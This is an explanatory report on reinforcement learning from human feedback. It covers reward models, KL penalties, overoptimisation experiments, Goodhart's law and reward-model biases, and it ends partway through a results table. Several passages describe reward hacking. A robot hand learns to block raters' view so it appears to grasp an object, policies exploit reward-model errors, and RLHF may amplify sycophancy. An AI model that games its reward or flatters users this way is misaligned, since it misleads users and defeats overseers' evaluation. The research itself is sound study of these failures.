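# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it fails outside what the raters judged, and the evidence

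## How human feedback trains a model, and what the raters never saw

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. For a language model, a rater usually compares two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best. A second model learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first applied the method in its modern form around 2017, to simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the chatbot with RLHF.

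The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. Nobody has a formula for a kind reply to someone panicking about a presentation, yet most readers can tell which of two replies is kinder. However, raters judge only a limited sample of prompts and answers, and the finished model receives and produces a far wider range.

### From predicted text to scored answers

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model from Meta prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name George W. Bush, followed by governors, senators and scraps of web metadata. Tülu 3, an open model that has had later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. These later stages are collectively called post-training.

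In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the founding method for language models that follow instructions. They turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

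From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired contests. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these chances the same. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

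The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying quality, which raters judge with some noise. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of how much information this can lose. Suppose that raters always value type A answers at 1. They value type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook the merit and value them at 0. Type B is worth 4 on average by the raters' own valuations, but type A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets a fitted score about 0.4 higher, because comparisons record which answer won but not by how much.

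### Optimising against the score

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is now the policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step.

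Left to itself, the process can end in gibberish that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The training goal is to find the policy π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that has exactly doubled the probability of every answer it still gives has moved about 0.7 nats. The weight β sets how strongly movement is penalised, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The main reason for the penalty is that it keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues,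 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). It also preserves variety in the policy's answers.

This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

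If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the better-scoring one ends up with 73% of the probability at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it is favoured by about 22,000 to 1. Now suppose there is also an answer with a starting probability of one in a million, which the reward model mistakenly scores 2 points above everything else. At β = 1, its probability rises only to about seven in a million, but at β = 0.1 the odds are nearly 500 to 1 in its favour. Real training runs stop well short of this mathematical limit and may never sample a one-in-a-million answer. Still, the arithmetic explains why small scoring errors can matter so much, and why overoptimisation (pushing the score past the point where real quality starts to fall) is a persistent concern.

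A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which developers draw n answers from the policy, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers then fine-tune the policy on the answers they kept.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This works because the solution above can be inverted, so the ratio of a policy's new probability for an answer to its old one implies a reward for that answer.

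### The rater distribution and its four edges

All the human information in this procedure comes from what this report calls the rater distribution, which consists of the prompts, answers and people that the feedback came from, and the conditions under which the raters judged. A deployed model can operate outside this distribution in any of these four respects.

An optimised policy can give answers unlike any that the raters compared. Suppose someone asks for a two-line message declining an invitation. The raters had compared a handful of short, polite refusals, but the optimised policy now writes one with three thank-yous and praise for the host's cooking. The reward model still scores it, as it does any text. For InstructGPT, most comparisons came from the supervised models, before optimisation had changed the answers. Casper and colleagues point out that reward models tend to be inaccurate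 away from their training data, which is where optimisation leads the policy. The safeguard is coverage, or how well the collected comparisons span the answers that a policy might give. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines coverage through the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and that answer's probability in the collected data. An answer that the policy gives 20% of the time, and that appeared once in 10,000 collected samples, has a ratio of 2,000.

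Raters are also asked to judge things they cannot judge reliably. Suppose a tenant pastes in a thirty-page lease and asks for a summary. A rater with only a few minutes picks the clearer of two summaries and does not notice that it omits the penalty for moving out early. The reward model then learns from a choice the rater made without knowing about the omission. Casper and colleagues cite a similar case from robotics. People judged from flat images whether a simulated hand was grasping an object, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where people could not tell whether it was grasping the object.

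A model can also fail on prompts unlike those collected for its training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

The raters also differed from many of the people who use the model. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. A user in Nairobi who asks for a condolence letter to a colleague's family may get one whose tone suited those contractors but seems cold to the family. Because of cost, most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, so the data rarely showed where raters would have disagreed.

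A model does not always fail outside what its raters judged. Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in French. It could also often answer questions about code, which were rare in training too. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could predict the choices of people whose judgments were not in their training data. They trained the models on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because all five groups had passed the same screening test. Some behaviour carries over and some does not, and developers cannot tell which from the training procedure alone.

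In 2023, Casper and colleagues published the best-known survey of these problems. They sorted them by the stage at which they arise: collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model, and training the policy. Unreliable or unrepresentative raters are a problem at the feedback stage, and wrong scores for unfamiliar answers are a problem at the reward model stage. The policy stage has its own problems, since a policy can learn the wrong lesson even from correct rewards if the situations it meets later differ from those in training. Casper and colleagues also separated "tractable" problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, from "fundamental" ones, which would need a different method or other safeguards. They classed simple carelessness among raters as tractable, and people's inability to evaluate very hard tasks as fundamental, but they concede that the distinction is not sharp.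 The survey's description of practice is now out of date, because few leading developers still run feedback, reward model and policy as one self-contained pipeline.

### Why blame is hard to assign

Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several components of post-training. Developers use written principles for part of the work that raters once did. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model criticises and revises answers using a list of principles, then picks the better of two answers according to a principle. Those choices replace human choices as comparison data. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models to consult its safety policies. Developers also have language models write a rubric for a particular prompt, listing the criteria for a good answer, and then reward answers that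 meet those criteria.

When a program can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the result of the check can serve as the reward. Tülu 3's training combined about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs with roughly 10,000 checkable prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek centred the training of its R1 model on checkable problems at large scale, then finished with a stage that mixed such problems with reward models for general preferences. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), developers have since moved towards training many specialist models and then training a single final model to learn from them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, learned from nine specialist models.

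A flattering answer from a model of this kind might therefore come from a human comparison, an AI judge, one of the specialists or pretraining. According to the formula for the optimal policy, an answer can be common after training because of its starting probability or its score. The two also interact. Casper and colleagues describe a base model in which a confident tone and correct answers tend to occur together. The reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores, and training then reinforces the confidence. They concluded in 2023 that RLHF could in some cases amplify sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but that the extent to which RLHF caused it was unclear.

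Other parts of a deployed system also shape its responses. Developers can use a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, to supply today's date or correct an unwanted habit. Separate filters may block a request before the model answers it, in which case the refusal is not evidence of how the model was trained. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, therefore warn against inferring a mechanism from a symptom.

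Besides the question about socks, InstructGPT mishandled one about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, answering that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this over-hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. If they were right, the model learned to hedge too much from the feedback it received, whereas its similar-looking mistake about socks reflects something missing from that feedback.

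Stronger evidence comes from comparing the same model immediately before and after RLHF, with the same prompts and no other changes. The choice of "before" matters. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced less toxic text than the original GPT-3, which looks like a success for RLHF. Yet the model after supervised fine-tuning alone was the least toxic of all, so the credit does not belong to the reinforcement learning stage. (Its low toxicity may have come cheaply, since raters liked its answers least and some may have been very short or broken.)

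A second test varies the strength of optimisation while keeping the starting model and the reward model fixed. If a behaviour grows steadily as β falls, or as n rises in best-of-n, optimisation against that reward model is very likely driving it. The test is not always conclusive. InstructGPT's scores fell on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, and raising β never fully restored them, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates did. It also helps to check whether raters or the reward model favoured the behaviour in the comparisons, and to retrain the same starting model on different preference data.

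Outsiders can seldom run these tests on a commercial product, because the tests require intermediate versions of the model and the feedback used to train it. Open models only partly solve this problem. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

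## What happens when a model is optimised too far against its reward model

Training against a reward model usually improves a policy at first, and overoptimisation begins only later. Researchers can measure this turning point more cleanly than most RLHF failures because they can vary optimisation strength while holding everything else fixed.

### How optimisation finds the errors

The reward model has no data to correct its errors on answers unlike those that raters compared, so it can score them too low or too high. When a score is too low, the policy misses a good option. Too high a score does more harm, because optimisation favours high-scoring answers even when the scores are wrong.

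The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n answers from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers is a dud that the reward model scores above everything else. The developer gets a dud about 1% of the time with ten draws, about 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. As the number of draws rises, the benefit of choosing among the correctly scored answers grows more and more slowly. At some point the harm from the extra duds outweighs the added benefit.

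Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update changes what the policy samples next. If the reward model slightly overrates a third thank-you in the two-line message declining an invitation, the policy starts to include one more often. Some of its new samples then contain four or five, and if these score higher still, the next update favours them. After enough updates, the policy gives answers that the starting policy would almost never have given. No rater has judged these answers, and none will mark down the extra thank-yous unless the developers collect new feedback.

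### Measuring the turning point

Tracing this rise and fall with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a model. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on the InstructGPT contractors' choices. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

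The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, two short formulas fit the gold reward R well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a determines the early gains, and b determines how quickly they diminish. The paper calls them α and β, but neither is the weight on the KL penalty. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method, so each formula needs its own pair of values.

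For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of draws. It is log n − (n−1)/n. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.2. The gold reward then develops like this:

| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

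The gain peaks at d = a/2b = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. Sixteen draws give almost 80% of the maximum gain. Going from 1,400 draws to 60,000 takes over forty times as much computation and loses about 7% of that maximum.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still fit. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they could not have adjusted the formula to suit the new results. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy, but the alternatives the team tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

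In reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so it is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to 20 and makes it about a third higher. Larger reward models had a smaller b but nearly the same a, so they did little for the early gains, but the policy could be optimised further before it got worse.

More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Under some simplifying assumptions, the formula also implies that covering the same distance in k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons, would add b·d·log k to the final gold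 reward.

Policy size seemed to have little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting policy in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a developer cannot take a number of nats that is safe for best-of-n and apply it to reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

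### What the penalty does, and what averages hide

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard against over-optimisation, acted like early stopping in these experiments. A larger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given divergence the penalty didn't change the gold score. It did raise the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues therefore switched the penalty off in their other runs, though they warned that the result could depend heavily on training settings.

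The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, "A sponge" scored highest on a proxy with 12 million parameters, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

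An average can hide failures on particular prompts. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared answers to the same prompts at successive points in the training of small, GPT-2-sized policies. With no KL penalty, the proxy score rose while an AI judge's rating fell in 37 of 256 cases, or 14%. In 3 of the 12 training set-ups, this pattern appeared on some individual prompts but not in the averages over all prompts. The rate did not fall steadily as β, the weight on the KL penalty, rose. It was under 1% at β = 0.01 but 9% at β = 0.03. Because the counts are small and the models are tiny, these results are mainly a reason to check individual prompts.

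### Goodhart's law, and why noise is not enough

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

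- **Regressional.** The measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so selecting on it partly selects for something else. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal.** Selection leads to a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. If longer answers were always better among those that raters compared, a reward model may keep adding points for length well past the point where length helps.
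- **Causal.** Measure and goal go together only because of something else. If raters liked long answers because they were more informative, padding an answer raises its score without informing anyone.
- **Adversarial.** The system under measurement manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought that their models were too weak for this, and warned that their formulas might break down for models that were not.

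Simple noise falls under the regressional heading, and it would be the least worrying explanation for overoptimisation. But it cannot produce the downturn on its own. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Of any rise in the proxy score, the share that is real is then

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

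If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, a 2-point rise in the proxy score brings an average gain of 1 point in the gold score. If the noise has four times the variance, the average gain is only 0.4 points. Both gains are smaller than the developer hoped for, but the answers keep improving on average however far the optimisation goes.

Something else must have caused the gold score to fall. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall, and so most of the b term, to extremal effects, as the policy left the range of answers on which the proxy had learned. They linked regressional effects to the shortfall in a, which reflects the gold score rising more slowly than the proxy score. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but the experiment did not measure the mechanisms separately.

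### When errors have heavy tails

The argument about noise also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. It proves that, with such errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence, yet give answers no better than the starting policy's.

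A policy can raise its average reward by very rarely producing answers that the reward model overrates enormously. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. If the policy makes errors above 1,000 happen in 1% of answers instead of one in a billion, its average reward rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead makes errors above a million happen once in 100,000 answers, it gains at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^−t, gaining 10 points this way requires about 10 nats however large t is. A KL penalty that strongly discourages this exploit under an exponential tail can therefore have almost no effect on it under a heavy one.

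When errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and there is no upper limit to how good an answer can be, true quality rises without limit as β approaches zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this line of work to errors that are not independent of the goal.

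To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a roughly normal distribution. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random text had light tails, but its scores for the chat model's text, which is closer to real use, did. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points.

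These tests make heavy tails an unlikely cause of the downturn in Gao's experiment, but do not rule them out. The tests could measure only the distribution of rewards, which is indirect evidence about errors, and a more powerful search might have found higher scores. OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones. Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that the bad policies exist. Training would have to sample the extremely rare answers before it could make them more common.

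Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that errors depend on quality, so the answers the reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. Errors can cause problems even if they average zero at every level of quality. For example, if a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but is erratic on mediocre ones, the highest scores will go almost entirely to mediocre answers it happened to overrate, no matter how strictly one selects. If they are right, the natural remedy is to make the reward model's errors less systematic, which a stronger KL penalty would not do.

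### How much more data would help

Gao's team could not find as neat a formula for the amount of feedback as for the size of the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. In their mathematical model, the average gain over the starting policy can never exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt. This share is a proxy for how well feedback on one prompt carries over to others.

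The formula takes the smaller of two limits. The first is that a policy that may move K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random answers, which raises the reward by at most σ√(2K) if rewards are normally distributed. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data carry no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

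The second limit rises slowly. The ceiling is about 3.9σ when pM is 1,000 and about 4.9σ when pM is 100,000, so a hundred times as much feedback raises it by only about 27%. The divergence worth using grows from 7.6 nats to 12.2. Past that point, moving further from the starting policy cannot bring any gain that the data support, though it can still expose errors in the proxy. The formula gives only a ceiling and does not include a downturn. Aouad and his co-authors also constructed a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the ceiling, so the slow growth is a real feature of the model, not the result of a loose bound.

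They then tested the effect of training data, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, taken from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and found the highest gold reward each proxy could deliver. A curve based on the square root of log M accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noise-free, and about 95–96% when about a third of the labels differed from the clean ones. A straight line in M accounted for only about half.

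There is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Each curve is also based on only ten trained reward models. The mathematical model assumes that each answer's reward is independent of every other's, so comparing two answers gives no information about similar ones, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise to similar answers. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but they did not train any policies.

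### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then judged how often the resulting summaries beat those in the dataset.

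Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With a weak penalty, most models peaked after seeing only a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest of the first pass. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest held up better, and hardly overoptimised when trained with IPO. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula. The exact mathematical form of this well-established rise and fall is therefore still uncertain.

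The cause differs slightly from that in ordinary RLHF. DPO adjusts the policy until the preferred answer in each pair has gained enough probability relative to the rejected one, but it doesn't directly constrain answers outside the pairs. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, with one rater preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. Giving the first two answers 50% probability each satisfies the training objective perfectly, but so does giving them 1% each and the third 98%, even though no rater judged the third.

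Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods move substantial probability to sequences outside the data in a toy experiment with a single comparison between two sequences. In language models, too, the probability of the preferred answers often falls during training. Summaries were better when this fall was moderate and worse only when it was larger, so the lost probability evidently goes to other good answers at first.

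### A more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

Developers now often replace the single-number reward model with a generative one, a language model that compares two answers and writes a verdict, sometimes after reasoning at length. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the more accurate judge often did not train the better policy. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the choices of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, then used the trained judges to train policies to write short stories. Some judges reasoned before answering and others gave only a verdict.

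On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks by the end of training, dropping 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained with the verdict-only judges.

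The same thing happened with two versions of one reasoning judge, taken from different points in its training. The earlier version, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the later one, with 82.3%. Accuracy is measured on a fixed set of existing answers, but a judge used in training must score new answers from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues had seen something similar in DPO, where the accuracy of the implied reward was almost unrelated to the quality of a model's summaries.

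The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the study does not establish that reasoning itself was the problem. Not every run overoptimised. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002 with a verdict-only judge, the gold rating generally rose. But they estimated that the policy with the best rating had moved only about 0.9 nats, so these runs may not have gone far enough for the rating to fall. Making the judge larger also helped, even when it was already bigger than the policy it was used to train.

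### Gold reward models are not people

The main weakness of nearly all this evidence is that a model judged the answers instead of people. Gao and colleagues measured the mismatch between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but they could not measure any mismatch between those labels and what people want, which they described as their main limitation. A rater who picks the more convincing of two wrong answers adds to the second mismatch, and a gold reward model trained on that choice repeats the mistake. In one small example, the sponge riddle, the gold model scored the answer about a pothole above "A sponge", the standard solution.

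Synthetic experiments could understate the problem because gold and proxy models often come from the same family and may share blind spots. Where they do, a policy that exploits a shared error also earns a high gold score, and the experiment records an improvement. The gold models in these studies were also more consistent than human raters, who disagree with one another and with themselves. This inconsistency may change where quality peaks in ways that synthetic labels do not reproduce.

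*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence that the downturn is real. The researchers trained a range of policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising each to a different degree against the same reward model, and asked human labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became negatively correlated with them, so people tended to like a summary less when its predicted quality was higher.

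The same team also optimised against ROUGE, a much older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. Quality again rose and then fell, but it peaked sooner than with the learned reward model and at a much lower level. Overoptimisation can therefore happen without human feedback, and in that comparison a reward model learned from people was the safer target. The human experiment was less detailed than the synthetic ones. It covered one task and an early reward model, with too few measurements to test the formulas or predict where quality would peak for a modern chatbot.

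The story-writing experiment shows how much results can depend on the choice of gold model. Its gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of held-out vote outcomes, but those votes were on stories written by people. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy's highest-rated version began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different and much larger AI judge to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the stories from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

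## Features that reward models overvalue

Many of the errors that optimisation exploits involve ordinary features of text. Reward models can add or subtract points for length, list formatting, technical vocabulary or an admission of doubt, even when the feature doesn't affect the answer's quality.

### How a sign of quality becomes a target

Raters may choose an answer with a numbered list because it is also more complete. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, that answer won 65.5% of the time. A reward model based only on list formatting would fit these choices by scoring lists 0.64 points higher. If two answers started out equally likely and differed only in format, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would produce the list about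 600 times as often.

A real reward model also reads the content, but imperfectly. Suppose it forms a noisy impression of how much better one answer is than another. Let ρ be the correlation between a format feature and true quality, and let v be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of true quality. If everything follows a normal distribution and both quality and the feature have a standard deviation of 1, the best prediction of quality uses these relative weights:

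weight on format / weight on apparent quality = ρv / (1 − ρ²)

Without noise, format gets no weight. With ρ = 0.3, the ratio of format's weight to content's is 0.33 when the noise varies as much as quality does, and 1.3 when its variance is four times as large. The worse a reward model is at judging content, the more it should rely on format to predict which of two existing answers raters chose. Using the same model as a training target is subject to the causal form of Goodhart's law, because a policy can add bullet points to any answer.

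Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compare two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One was short and correct. The other was long, with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone". FsfairX, an open reward model, scored them almost equally, with the false answer 0.016 points higher. On RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for testing reward models, FsfairX picked the better answer 95.1% of the time when that answer was the longer one and 77.9% when it was the shorter. A reward model ten times its size had almost no gap (96.7% against 95.7%), so the problem is not inevitable.

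### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features separately: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any side effects of rewriting were present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the Skywork data and three commercial chat models acting as judges.

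The reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. The high rate for lists is not necessarily a fault, because people chose lists about as often and disagreed with the models on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose the exaggerated version far more often than people did, and disagreed with them on more than half the pairs. The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with them about 41% of the time. The commercial judges chose sycophantic answers 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

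On average across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Jargon fits the explanation above especially well. In the training comparisons, answers with jargon won slightly more often than they lost (54.4%), but people liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two answers. Jargon may have done well in the training data because knowledgeable answers tend to contain it.

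The team then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose for lists and sycophancy, which the reward models had not overvalued before. The percentages are rough because there were only 100 short English questions per feature.

Such tests can find only features researchers think to look for. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to propose what a reward model was responding to. They checked each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model FsfairX, only 48% of the best version's proposals passed both checks, so identifying what a reward model responds to is still difficult.

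### Length, hedging, position and style

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of strong reward models. It tested three models from the Skywork family (including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard), one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model, DeBERTa.

To test the effect of length, the team used school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model that rewards correctness should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not it is padded.

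| Reward model | Correct answer wins, concise (%) | Correct answer wins, padded (%) | Padded, after correction (%) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1 |

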